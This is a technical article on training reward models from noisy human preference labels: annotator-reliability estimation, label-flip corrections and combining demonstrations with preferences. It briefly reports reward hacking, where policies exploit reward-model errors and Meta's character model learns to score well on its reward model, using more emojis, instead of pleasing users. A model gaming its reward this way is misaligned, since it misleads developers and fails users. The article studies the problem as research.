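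At an accuracy of 60%, about 10% of an apparent gain is real. At 75%, half of it is real, and at 90%, about 90% is. Test-label errors can therefore badly distort a forecast. For the reward model that scored 70% because a quarter of its test labels were wrong, the forecast would be that 35% of its apparent gains are real, when about 90% are.

Real reward models did not always follow this curve. In one case, the true reward hardly fell as the researchers selected harder for the learned reward. In another case with similar accuracies, the true reward fell clearly, which independent noise alone would not cause.

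### Accurate rankings with little to learn from

Razin and colleagues explain one reason accuracy can mislead. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between them. Suppose a policy tends to write three answers to a question, and one reward model correctly scores them, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Switching to the best answer barely raises the reward, so the policy changes slowly. A second reward model scores the same answers 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. It has the top two in the wrong order but quickly moves the policy away from the worst.

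They measured this distance as reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers the policy is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying every score by a constant would change the variance, so they put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

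In the experiment, an existing reward model served as the true reward. The researchers trained five other reward models on its labels, using different mixtures of answers from the policy and from other language models. They also made a perfectly accurate but nearly flat version of the true reward by squeezing its scores together without changing their order. They then trained a small language model with each of these reward models.

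Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, in large part because of the flattened reward, which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow. These correlations are based on only six reward models.

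The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training went on. Policies trained on the learned reward models stopped improving sooner, and some got worse as they exploited errors in the reward. In best-of-n sampling, which depends only on how responses are ranked, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

The source of the test answers mattered too. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the reward model trained only on other models' answers was right on 76% of pairs written by other models but on 59% of pairs written by the policy. The one trained only on the policy's answers was right on 63% of the other models' pairs and 66% of the policy's. A standard test uses answers from many models, so it would favour the first reward model, yet reward models of that type trained policies poorly. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers.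 Their reward models differed only in how many training labels were flipped, which probably hurt accuracy on every kind of answer, whereas Razin and colleagues varied which answers the reward models had seen.

### Judging the trained policies

A developer can instead train a policy on each candidate reward model and compare the policies. This takes a full training run per candidate, and someone still has to judge the results. Annotators who like long answers would favor the policy that pads its answers, just as they chose padded answers when labeling.

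A reward model is even less reliable for evaluating a policy trained against it. Nie and colleagues report that the reward model trained on user conversations scored replies from the twelfth version of Meta's characters above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions before and after it mostly had win rates between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, scored the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long trial with randomly assigned users, the share of people who engaged with the characters barely changed, and the amount of engagement among those who did fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between its two reward models, as a warning that the policy has learned to score well on the reward model instead of pleasing users.

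## Estimating and correcting for each annotator's reliability

Developers can allow for annotators' mistakes during training instead of first finding and removing every bad label. The simplest correction assumes one error rate for the whole team. More detailed corrections estimate each annotator's reliability, either overall or on each kind of question. These need more labels and an assumption about whose labels are right.

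### One error rate for everyone

Christiano and colleagues assumed that all annotators answer at random 10% of the time, so they replaced the predicted probability $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. When the predicted rewards for a pair differ by 10, a label that contradicts the prediction narrows that gap with a gradient below 0.001, compared with almost exactly 1 without this correction.

The same kind of correction can restore gaps that random flips have shrunk. In the earlier example, flipping 10% of the labels turned a 90/10 split into 82/18 and shrank the learned gap from 2.20 to 1.52. A reward model that predicts $0.8P + 0.1$ matches the recorded split when $P$ is 0.9, so it learns the original gap of 2.20. The developer still needs more labels than with a careful team, and must know the error rate. If only 5% of labels had flipped and the formula still assumed 10%, the learned gap would be 2.94.

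Similar corrections exist for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, mention several. One is Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024 for labels that flip at random. Write $\ell$ for the ordinary loss on a recorded label, $\ell'$ for the loss if the label had gone the other way, and $\varepsilon$ for the flip rate. Robust DPO trains on

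$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 0.1, this is $1.125\,\ell - 0.125\,\ell'$. Its average over the possible flips equals the loss on the unflipped label. A simpler variant, conservative DPO, trains on $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,\ell'$, which treats every label as 90% certain. That stops the language model from becoming overconfident, but it shrinks the gap in the example further, from 1.52 to 1.13.

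### A separate number for each annotator

A single error rate works badly when annotators differ widely. Suppose one answer is better than another by 2 on the reward scale, and three annotators compare them equally often. The first marks the better answer 88% of the time and the second 65%. The third has misread the form and marks the better answer only 12% of the time. Overall, the better answer receives 55% of the labels, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.2 instead of 2.

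Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe such annotators with the Boltzmann-rational model. Each annotator $s$ has a reliability $\beta_s$, which multiplies the reward difference:

$$P(s \text{ prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_s (r_A - r_B)}}$$

The three annotators in the example have β values of 1, 0.3 and −1. Suppose the researchers know these values, and know that one answer is better by 2, but not which one. A label for answer A then multiplies the odds that A is the better answer by the factor in the table's third column. The last column gives the logarithm of this factor, which is the amount the label adds to the log odds.

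| β | Chooses the better answer | Odds from one label for A | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 in favour | 2 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.8 to 1 in favour | 0.6 |
| −1 | 12% | 7.4 to 1 against | −2 |

Each label therefore counts in proportion to its annotator's β. If the annotator with a β of 1 picks A and the other two pick B, the total is 2 − 0.6 + 2, or 3.4. The odds are about 30 to 1 that A is better, although a majority vote would choose B. It takes four labels from people with a β of 0.3 to outweigh one from the reliable annotator. Labels from someone who guesses, with a β of 0, don't change the total. Labels from someone who reliably picks the worse answer are as informative as those from someone who reliably picks the better one, provided the researchers know to reverse them.

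An older method, Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues proposed in 2013, also gives each annotator one number. As Shejole and colleagues explain, it mixes two Bradley-Terry models, one with the true rewards and one with every reward reversed:

$$P(s \text{ prefers A to B}) = q_s\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1 - q_s)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $q_s$ is the annotator's reliability, which is 1 for a careful annotator, 0.5 for a guesser and 0 for someone who reverses every choice. This is the flip formula with a separate flip rate for each person. The two models make different predictions about obvious pairs. In the table, $q$ is set so that both annotators do equally well at a difference of 2.

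| Reward difference | β = 0.3 | Crowd-BT, q = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 6 | 86% | 69% |
| 10 | 95% | 69% |

The Boltzmann form suits an annotator who finds close pairs hard but recognizes large differences in quality. Crowd-BT suits an annotator who misclicks or stops paying attention, and so makes mistakes on easy pairs almost as often as on hard ones. Real annotators probably do some of both.

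### Estimating rewards and reliabilities together

If researchers knew the rewards, they could measure each annotator's reliability by checking their choices. They could also estimate the rewards by weighting the labels if they knew how reliable each annotator was. Since they know neither at the start, Shejole and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, a general technique that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and updating everything that depends on them. Their version, BoRaEM, gives each item its own reward.

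1. Start with a guess for every item's reward and every annotator's β.
2. For each label, multiply the annotator's β by the reward of the chosen item minus the reward of the rejected one. Call the result $\eta$ and calculate $\kappa = \tanh(\eta/2)/(2\eta)$, or ¼ if $\eta$ is zero. This number replaces the awkward logistic curve with a quadratic one, so that the next two steps have exact solutions.
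3. Keep the rewards fixed and update each annotator's β. If $d_i$ is the chosen item's reward minus the rejected item's reward in the annotator's label $i$, the new value is

$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

4. Keep the β values fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards. Each item's new reward is a weighted average of the rewards of the items it met, moved up for every win and down for every loss. When the annotator's β is negative, a win moves the item down.
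5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle, then return to step 2. Stop when a full round no longer changes anything.

Suppose an annotator judged ten pairs, the two items in each pair currently differ by 2 in reward, and the annotator's β starts at 1. Then $\kappa$ is 0.19 for every label. If the annotator chose the higher-reward item nine times, the $d_i$ add up to 16 and the new β is 16/15.2, or 1.05. If they chose it five times, the sum and the new β are both 0. If they chose it only once, the new β is −1.05. With the rewards unchanged, further rounds would bring β to 1.10 in the first case and −1.10 in the last.

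Doubling every reward and halving every β would not change the predictions, so the researchers rescale the rewards to a standard size after each round. They show that a round never makes the observed labels less probable. The process ends where no small change would improve the fit, though a larger one might.

### Small gains on clean data, large gains with spammers

The researchers tested BoRaEM on two collections of real labels. In one, 4,091 people picked the older face in pairs of photographs, giving about 250,000 labels on 9,150 photographs. In the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read, giving about 11,800 labels on 472 passages. The table shows how often each method ordered two items correctly, based on the real ages of the people photographed and the passages' standard reading levels. HBTL, a method from 2020, fits the same Boltzmann formula by gradient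 descent.

| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the face data, estimating the reliability of 4,091 annotators raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The gain was small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed gold questions, which paired faces with a large age difference. Each photograph also appeared in about 55 comparisons, enough for most random mistakes to average out. The reading-difficulty data had fewer labels per item, and the gain there was 1.5 to 2 points. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over its closest rivals on the face data was speed. It finished in under 7 seconds, while HBTL took 83 seconds and Crowd-BT took 138.

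The researchers then added synthetic spammers to the face data. In one test the spammers chose at random, in another they always picked the photograph on the same side, in a third they reversed the right answer, and a fourth test mixed all three types equally. Each spammer labelled about as many pairs as a real annotator, and spammers made up as much as 44% of the annotators. As their share grew, the plain model's ranking became much worse, while BoRaEM and HBTL stayed ahead of the other methods, with Crowd-BT somewhat behind them.

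The type of spammer matters a great deal when a method pools all the labels. Suppose honest annotators pick the older face 80% of the time on some pair. If 44% of the team guesses, the older face still gets 67% of the labels. If 44% instead reverse their answers, its share falls to 53%, which is hard to distinguish from a tie. A method that gives the reversers a negative β can use their labels.

These tests suggest that estimating reliability mainly protects against unreliable annotators. A company that already screens its annotators and checks them with gold questions can expect little improvement, while one that buys labels from an open website could gain a lot.

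Each extra parameter also has to be estimated from the data. The people who judged reading difficulty gave only 19 labels each on average. Even if the true rewards were known and differed by 2 in every pair, a β of 1 could be estimated from 19 labels only to within about 0.7 either way. In simulations without reversed annotators, the methods that estimate reliability did best when labels were plentiful and lost some accuracy when labels were sparse.

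### Reliability estimates in language-model training

BoRaEM ranks a fixed list of items, but training a language model requires scores for answers that nobody has compared. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) first estimates reliability, then uses the results to train language models by DPO. Its main dataset is MultiPref, which 227 annotators labelled.

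They gave each annotator a table of nine probabilities instead of one number. For each possible truth (A is better, B is better, or the two are equal), the table contains the probability that the annotator gives each of the three labels. Unlike a single β, the table can represent someone who calls too many ties. An expectation-maximisation procedure alternates between estimating the true label of each pair and updating the annotators' tables.

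The researchers dropped every pair whose most probable label was a tie. This removed 29% of the pairs, compared with 12% when all annotators counted equally. They also gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the method raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered that of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 78.2% to 77.1%. With Llama, weighting pairs by agreement without the reliability estimates gave 42.5%, slightly worse than ordinary DPO.

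It isn't clear how much of the gain came from knowing which annotators were reliable. Huang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2, which doesn't record who gave each score, so they used each score's position in the list as the annotator's identity. Arena-Hard scores still rose, from 35.0% to 36.7% with Llama and from 74.8% to 76.9% with Qwen. If the positions don't correspond to particular people, this improvement probably came from dropping close pairs.

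The lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to annotators who had labelled very few pairs. Dismissing everyone with a low score would therefore remove some annotators only because they had labelled too few pairs to judge their reliability.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while the language model trains. Their labels are categories instead of preferences, for example whether a comment on Wikipedia is a personal attack. REALM predicts each label as a mixture of the language model's answer and a random guess among the $K$ options:

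$$P(\text{label}) = \beta_s\,P_{\text{model}}(\text{label}) + \frac{1-\beta_s}{K}$$

Training adjusts the language model and every $\beta_s$ together, and it needs only one label per item. The test on Wikipedia comments used the 150 annotators who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, REALM raised the accuracy of a small language model from 84.7% to 92.4%. The gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary group of annotators, since the test left out everyone in the middle. REALM made almost no difference on emotion labels from trained annotators of similar quality.

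The estimated reliabilities were much less accurate for questions with two options, the form most preference labels take. The researchers simulated an annotator who gave the right answer 90% of the time. On questions with three to five options, REALM estimated this annotator's reliability to be between 0.81 and 0.99. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, the estimates were between 0.28 and 0.44. Taken literally, 0.28 would mean the annotator was right no more than 64% of the time.

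Careful and careless annotators are harder to tell apart when there are two options than when there are five, because a random guess is right half the time rather than a fifth of the time. REALM still ranked the annotators in the right order. For preference labels, such estimates could be good enough for weighting one person's labels against another's, but a company shouldn't report them as accuracy rates or base pay on them.

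### Annotators with different specialities

A pharmacist may judge answers about medicines well and answers about tax badly. A single reliability score for that person would overweight the tax labels and underweight the medical ones. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) let β depend on the pair as well as the annotator, and tested what happens when a team consists of specialists.

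They used four synthetic annotators, whose areas of expertise were spread evenly across the behaviours the simulated robot could show. Each annotator's β was highest at the centre of their area and fell with distance from it. For some pairs of clips, every annotator had a low β, typically because the two clips came from different annotators' areas. The learning algorithm was PEBBLE, a standard method for training simulated robots from preferences, which treats all labels alike.

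The researchers compared choosing an annotator at random with always choosing the one with the highest β for the pair of clips. They also tried pairing similar clips, so that both would fall within one annotator's expertise. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs. In one task the agent balanced a pole on a cart, and in the other a two-legged figure learned to walk.

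| Annotator and choice of clips | Pole on a cart | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Random annotator, clips on which reward models disagreed | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Best specialist, clips on which reward models disagreed | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Best specialist, similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Best specialist, both criteria for clips | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the right specialist more than tripled the walker's reward. The pole result is less certain because the runs varied so much that a difference of 360 could be due to chance. Choosing only similar clips seemed to hurt in that task, possibly because two nearly identical clips give an annotator little to judge.

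The program read each annotator's true β before deciding whom to ask, so these results show what a company could gain from perfect knowledge of its annotators. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that this isn't feasible with people. They propose estimating expertise from how an annotator's answers vary across similar questions, or training a second network to predict it, but their preliminary attempts suggested that this would be hard.

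Later researchers have addressed parts of the problem. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) assumed that the reliabilities were known and chose the annotator whose answer would be most valuable, while Active Teacher Selection also infers the annotators' characteristics. Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025) estimated expertise that varies with the situation, but used a trusted set of labels to choose among the trained models.

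A compromise is to estimate one reliability per annotator for each broad subject. Ghiasvand and colleagues did this for three sets of questions, using three simulated annotators with different strengths. In the hardest case, where only one annotator was reliable on each set, the largest language model answered 61.4% of questions correctly with REALM and 54.9% with ordinary training, compared with 64.8% after training on correct labels. The method has to know which set a question belongs to, and dividing questions into more subjects leaves fewer labels per annotator in each. It also only weights existing labels and doesn't decide which annotator to ask next.

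### Deciding which annotators are right

All these estimates share a problem that more labels can't solve. In the Boltzmann formula, the probability of a label depends only on β multiplied by the reward difference. If every β and every reward changes sign, the two minus signs cancel and the predictions stay the same. In the example with three annotators, β values of 1, 0.3 and −1 and a reward difference of 2 give probabilities of 88%, 65% and 12% that they choose answer A. Values of −1, −0.3 and 1 with a difference of −2 give the same probabilities. In the first solution, A is better and the last annotator misread the form, while in the second, B is better and the last annotator is the only reliable one. A policy trained on the wrong solution would learn to do the opposite of what the designers want.

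BoRaEM's rescaling fixes the size of the rewards but not their sign. To fix the sign, researchers need more information, which can come from gold labels or from assuming that most annotators are competent. Crowd-BT uses gold labels to set the annotators' starting reliabilities.

Determining a reward model's sign takes very few gold labels, far fewer than measuring every annotator against them. Suppose a model with the right sign agrees with an expert on 80% of pairs, and the reversed model on 20%. If the expert labelled 11 pairs, the model with the right sign would agree on more than half of them about 99% of the time. The pairs should cover different subjects, because a team can be right about one and wrong about another.

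Hosseini and colleagues rely on a competent majority instead. Their method, TriTrust, learns a neural reward model together with a β for each annotator, which they call trust. Every annotator starts with the same positive trust, and the reward model initially scores every behaviour zero. The first update is therefore an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and its direction depends on what most annotators prefer. Trust then rises for annotators who agree with the reward model, drifts towards zero for those whose labels show no pattern, and falls below zero for those who consistently disagree, which reverses their labels.

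The researchers checked how often this found the right sign, using four simulated annotators and 200 runs for each team. For comparison, they also started the reward model with large random scores.

| Team | Random starting scores | Starting scores of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

When its starting scores were random, TriTrust first trusted the annotators who happened to agree with those scores, then reinforced that trust. When the scores started at zero, the majority determined the result, even if the majority was wrong. In a larger test with ten annotators, TriTrust found the right sign about 99% of the time whenever reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and did little better than chance when there were equal numbers of each. Annotators who guessed had little influence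 on the outcome.

TriTrust also produced better policies. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four annotators reversed the labels. The policy trained with TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, while the one trained with PEBBLE, which treats all annotators as equally reliable, hardly ever succeeded. For a walker trained on 500 labels from two reliable annotators and three who guessed, replacing one guesser with an annotator who reversed the labels raised the average reward from 263 to 533, as expected if TriTrust can correct reversed labels.

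All the annotators were simulated, however, and few real people reverse every choice. When an annotator reversed only some labels, TriTrust mostly gave that annotator's labels less weight instead of reversing them.

A pretrained language model may provide another way to settle the sign. In one of REALM's tests on PIQA, two of the three simulated annotators were right only 10% of the time, so the majority was usually wrong. After ordinary training, the largest language model got 26% of the answers right, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. With REALM it reached 76%, close to the 78% from training on correct labels. REALM has no negative reliabilities, so it couldn't reverse the two bad annotators' answers and instead reduced their weight almost to zero. This probably worked because the language model had already learned enough about everyday objects to favour the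 third annotator's answers from the start. A reward model built on a language model might benefit in the same way, though less on questions where its earlier training doesn't help.

The assumption of a competent majority fails where most people share a mistake. If nine annotators in ten don't know that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, the tenth will disagree with them on questions about it. The informed annotator then loses a little influence on every question if the method estimates a single β for each annotator. If it estimates a separate β for medical questions, the informed annotator's estimate could turn negative, and the method would then reverse their labels on those questions.

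### Shared habits and different aims

Reliability estimates also miss a habit that the whole team shares. If every annotator adds the same bonus for length, they all agree with the learned reward, which includes the bonus, and they all get a high β. A correction needs a separate term for the habit. Shejole and colleagues describe two methods that have one. FactorBT, from 2019, assumes that an annotator sometimes chooses by irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. BARP, from 2024, adds an annotator's bias for or against a group of items to the reward difference:

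$$P(s \text{ prefers A to B}) = \sigma\big((r_A - r_B) + \theta_s(\delta_A - \delta_B)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ marks whether an item belongs to the group and $\theta_s$ is the size of annotator $s$'s bias. If $\delta$ were instead the number of paragraphs, a $\theta_s$ of 0.5 would describe the preference for length in the earlier example. But somebody has to decide that length is irrelevant, because the labels look the same whether annotators were distracted by long answers or rightly preferred the extra detail.

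A more serious error occurs when annotators judge by different criteria, because β measures everyone against a single reward. Suppose one annotator consistently prefers warmer chatbot answers, while the rest of the team prefers more accurate ones. If warmth and accuracy are unrelated, that annotator's labels look like guesses and receive a β near 0.

People whose aims partly conflict with the majority's can end up with a negative β. In the earlier ibuprofen example, 60% of annotators wanted the shortest answer and 40% wanted a warning. Suppose the learned rewards follow the majority, with 2 for the bare yes, 1 for the short warning and 0 for the page of cautions. An annotator from the minority makes three choices:

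- the short warning over the page of cautions, for a difference of +1
- the short warning over the bare yes, for a difference of −1
- the page of cautions over the bare yes, for a difference of −2

The differences add up to −2, so BoRaEM's update gives this annotator a negative β, although every label was sincere and careful. The method then reverses all three labels, including the one on which the whole team agrees. Pooling everyone's labels equally had ranked the short warning first, as a compromise. With reliability weights, the bare yes ranks first, and each request for a warning from someone in the minority raises the score of the answer without one.

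## When demonstrations and preference labels conflict

Comparing annotators with one another can't reveal an aim they all share, but comparing their labels with demonstrations from someone outside the group sometimes can. In Montezuma's Revenge, the expert tester's recordings averaged 33,220 points, while the contractors who labeled clips marked down those in which the explorer died. How much weight a system should give to the demonstrations and the labels depends on what its designers assume about the tester and the contractors.

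### Automatic labels that favour the expert

The basic Atari method does not train the reward model on the demonstrations. It uses them only to train the policy, which it pushes throughout training to value the expert's actions above all others. This can conflict with the preference labels. In Enduro, where the tester drove poorly, additional labels improved the agent only when the researchers left the demonstrations out. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the push to imitate the expert, which helped in Enduro but hurt performance in games where the agent depends on demonstrations, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

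The demonstrations enter the reward model's training through automatic labels, which mark the expert's clips as better than clips from the policy's first attempts. These labels rest on the assumption that the expert beats the agent. They make up two-thirds of the reward model's first training set, and their share falls to 13% by the end of training.

The automatic labels helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. In Private Eye, they prevented the serious drop in performance caused by adding ordinary preference labels to imitation. Points are rare in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, so the synthetic annotator labeled many pairs as ties. The automatic labels may have helped in those two games because they always mark one of the pair as better.

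In Breakout, automatic labels favouring the tester's demonstrations made the agent worse. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations never showing the trick of tunnelling through the bricks. Demonstrations from a low-scoring tester don't always cause such harm. Agents also outscored the tester in Pong and Enduro, but the automatic labels made no significant difference there. The labels compare the tester's play only with the policy's first attempts, which were probably worse even in those games.

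All the runs with automatic labels used a synthetic annotator, so they don't show whether 1,000 labels in favour of the tester would have offset the contractors' dislike of deaths.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, paired demonstrations with random behaviour, so they only had to assume that the expert was better than an agent acting at random. In their simulations, this worked better than pairing demonstrations with other imperfect attempts.

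### Demonstrations first, labels second

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, let preference labels override demonstrations. Their method, DemPref, treats the demonstrations as a prior, a starting belief that later evidence can change. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot hand's distance from its goal and its height above the table, and learns the weights, $w$.

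Every set of weights starts out equally probable. Each demonstration $\xi$ then multiplies the probability of $w$ by

$$e^{\beta_D\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi)}$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ adds up the features over the demonstration and $\beta_D$ is the person's reliability as a demonstrator. Next, the program shows the person two new movements, chosen so that either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights. It updates its belief with the Bradley-Terry formula, using a separate reliability for labels, and repeats.

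Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that collecting demonstrations before labels is most efficient in this framework. A demonstration gives a rough idea of the whole reward, while a choice between two movements provides at most one bit of information but can settle a specific point.

DemPref assumes that one person with one reward provides both kinds of feedback, and that any conflict comes from noise. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Bıyık and colleagues cite a finding that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. These people's demonstrations are then consistently more aggressive than the driving they want, and a lower $\beta_D$ would only reduce this bias.

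Repeating a misleading demonstration compounds the error because the factors multiply. If one demonstration favours a reward by 4 to 1, three like it favour that reward by 64 to 1. In a simulated reaching task with a robot arm, Palan and colleagues found that DemPref, starting with one demonstration, learned as much from 10 labels as a method without demonstrations learned from 20. Starting with three demonstrations was worse than starting with one, though still better than starting with none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of demonstrating the task well, since several poor demonstrations can lead the program to assign high probability to the wrong reward.

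In one version of DemPref, the person also ranks the demonstration against two movements that the program generates. If the person ranks one of the new movements highest, it replaces the demonstration in the next round. The automatic Atari labels always treated the demonstration as better, whereas here the person decides. In simulation, this change helped most when the first demonstration was poor.

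### One formula for both kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations and labels as choices that differ only in the available options. Someone who gives a label chooses between two behaviours. Someone who gives a demonstration implicitly chooses among all the behaviours they could have shown. In either case, the probability of choosing $c$ from the options $C$ under reward $r$ is

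$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability β. A program can calculate this probability for every demonstration and label, multiply the results, and find the reward that best explains all the evidence. Like DemPref, this method assumes one person with one intended reward.

The designers also have to guess what the demonstrator could have done, and a wrong guess can mislead the program. Suppose a Breakout player can tunnel behind the wall, hit bricks one at a time, or drop the ball. One reward assigns these options 3, 1 and 0, and another assigns them 0, 1 and 0. The player demonstrates hitting bricks one at a time. With β set to 1, the probability of that choice is 11% under the first reward and 58% under the second, so the demonstration favours the second by about 5 to 1. But if the player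 didn't know about tunnelling, they were choosing between only two options. The probability is then 73% under either reward, so the demonstration provides no evidence about tunnelling.

### An example with two possible aims

Suppose a designer considers two possible target rewards for Montezuma's Revenge, "maximise score" and "avoid death", and initially thinks them equally likely. The expert's demonstrations are four times as probable under "maximise score" as under "avoid death". An annotator then labels five pairs of clips, each time preferring the one in which the explorer survives. The probability of that choice is 2/3 if the target is "avoid death" and 1/3 if it is "maximise score", so each label doubles the odds of "avoid death". The demonstrations put those odds at 1 to 4, and the five labels multiply them by 32, to 8 to 1.

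This calculation assumes that the annotator wants what the expert wants. If there is instead a 50% chance that the annotator wants to avoid death whatever the expert wants, the probability of the five labels when the target is "avoid death" is still (2/3)⁵, or 13.2%. When the target is "maximise score", it is the average of 13.2%, for an annotator who wants to avoid death anyway, and (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, for one who wants points. This average is 6.8%. The labels are now only 1.9 times as likely under "avoid death" as under "maximise score", so the combined odds are about 2 to 1 for "maximise score".

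The table shows how the result depends on the chance that the annotator has this personal aim. The last column assumes that the same annotator keeps labelling and the labels keep pointing the same way.

| Chance of a personal aim | Weight of five labels | Combined odds | Combined odds with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 8 to 1 for avoid death | Certainty for avoid death |
| 10% | 7.8 | 2 to 1 for avoid death | 2.5 to 1 for avoid death |
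| 25% | 3.7 | 1.1 to 1 for maximise score | Even |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.1 to 1 for maximise score | 2 to 1 for maximise score |
| 100% | 1 | 4 to 1 for maximise score | 4 to 1 for maximise score |

If there is a 50% chance that the annotator has a personal aim, their labels can never favour "avoid death" by more than 2 to 1, because even a thousand of them would still fit an annotator who dislikes deaths. Asking other people can help more. Suppose five annotators give one label each, and each independently has a 50% chance of having the personal aim. Each label then favours "avoid death" by 4 to 3. Together the five favour it by 4.2 to 1, which roughly cancels the demonstrations, and ten would outweigh the demonstrations by more than 4 to 1. But this works only if the annotators' aims vary independently. If all ten are following an instruction sheet that calls any death bad, the limit of 2 to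 1 applies to the whole team.

### Keeping both possibilities open

The example needs a probability for a personal aim, and designers will often have no good basis for choosing one. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, look for methods that still work when the designers' model of a person is wrong. Multiplying probabilities can fail badly in that case. If two sources confidently contradict each other, each candidate reward is very improbable according to at least one of them, so all the products are tiny. Bayes' rule rescales them to add up to 1, and the result can be meaningless.

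They give the example of an assistant that books flights for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheaper ones. Four flights are available:

- $1 for nine hours
- $2 for five hours
- $6 for two hours
- $9 for one hour

The best flight depends on how much an hour is worth to Alice. If it is worth less than 25 cents, the nine-hour flight is best. The five-hour flight is best up to $1.33, the two-hour flight up to $3, and the one-hour flight above that. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to treat all four as possible and ask Alice before it books.

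A simpler method is to add the two rewards with chosen weights. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) did this with one reward specified by a designer and another inferred from how a person had left their surroundings. With equal weights, the assistant would book the five-hour flight without asking, although neither source supported that choice. The paper also notes that using one reward as a prior doesn't remove the conflict.

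Krasheninnikov and colleagues also want a robot to act without asking when its sources agree. If both rewards lead a household robot to wash dishes with soap, it needn't ask about soap. This means fewer questions, but it offers no protection when both sources are wrong in the same way. Their two sources describe one person, Alice, so asking her resolves any conflict between them. When an expert and an annotator disagree, the designers first have to decide whom to ask.

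### Finding the cause of a conflict

If the target reward is what the expert wants, the most direct check is to have the expert label some pairs of clips. Random clips would seldom help, because few show the explorer both scoring and dying. The designers need pairs in which the explorer scores and then dies in one clip, and survives without scoring in the other.

In the worked example, the odds stood at 2 to 1 for "maximise score". If the expert labels as reliably as the annotator, five labels from the expert for the scoring clips would raise those odds to about 66 to 1. Five for the surviving clips would instead make the odds about 16 to 1 for "avoid death", and would suggest that the demonstrations didn't show what the expert wanted from the agent.

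Asking annotators for their reasons could also help. Ibarz and colleagues inferred from the labels and the learned reward's behaviour what the contractors were rewarding. If asked, one contractor might have said that dying loses points, a mistake about the game that a sentence of instruction would correct. Another might have said that they didn't want the explorer to die, which is a difference of aim. If that answer raised the chance of a personal aim from 50% to 90%, the five labels would count for only 1.1 to 1. A third might have said that they were following the instruction sheet, and the designers would then have to decide whether their instructions or the game's score expressed what they wanted. People can give convincing reasons for choices they never made, so an answer would be more trustworthy if the annotator's labels changed once the mistake was corrected.

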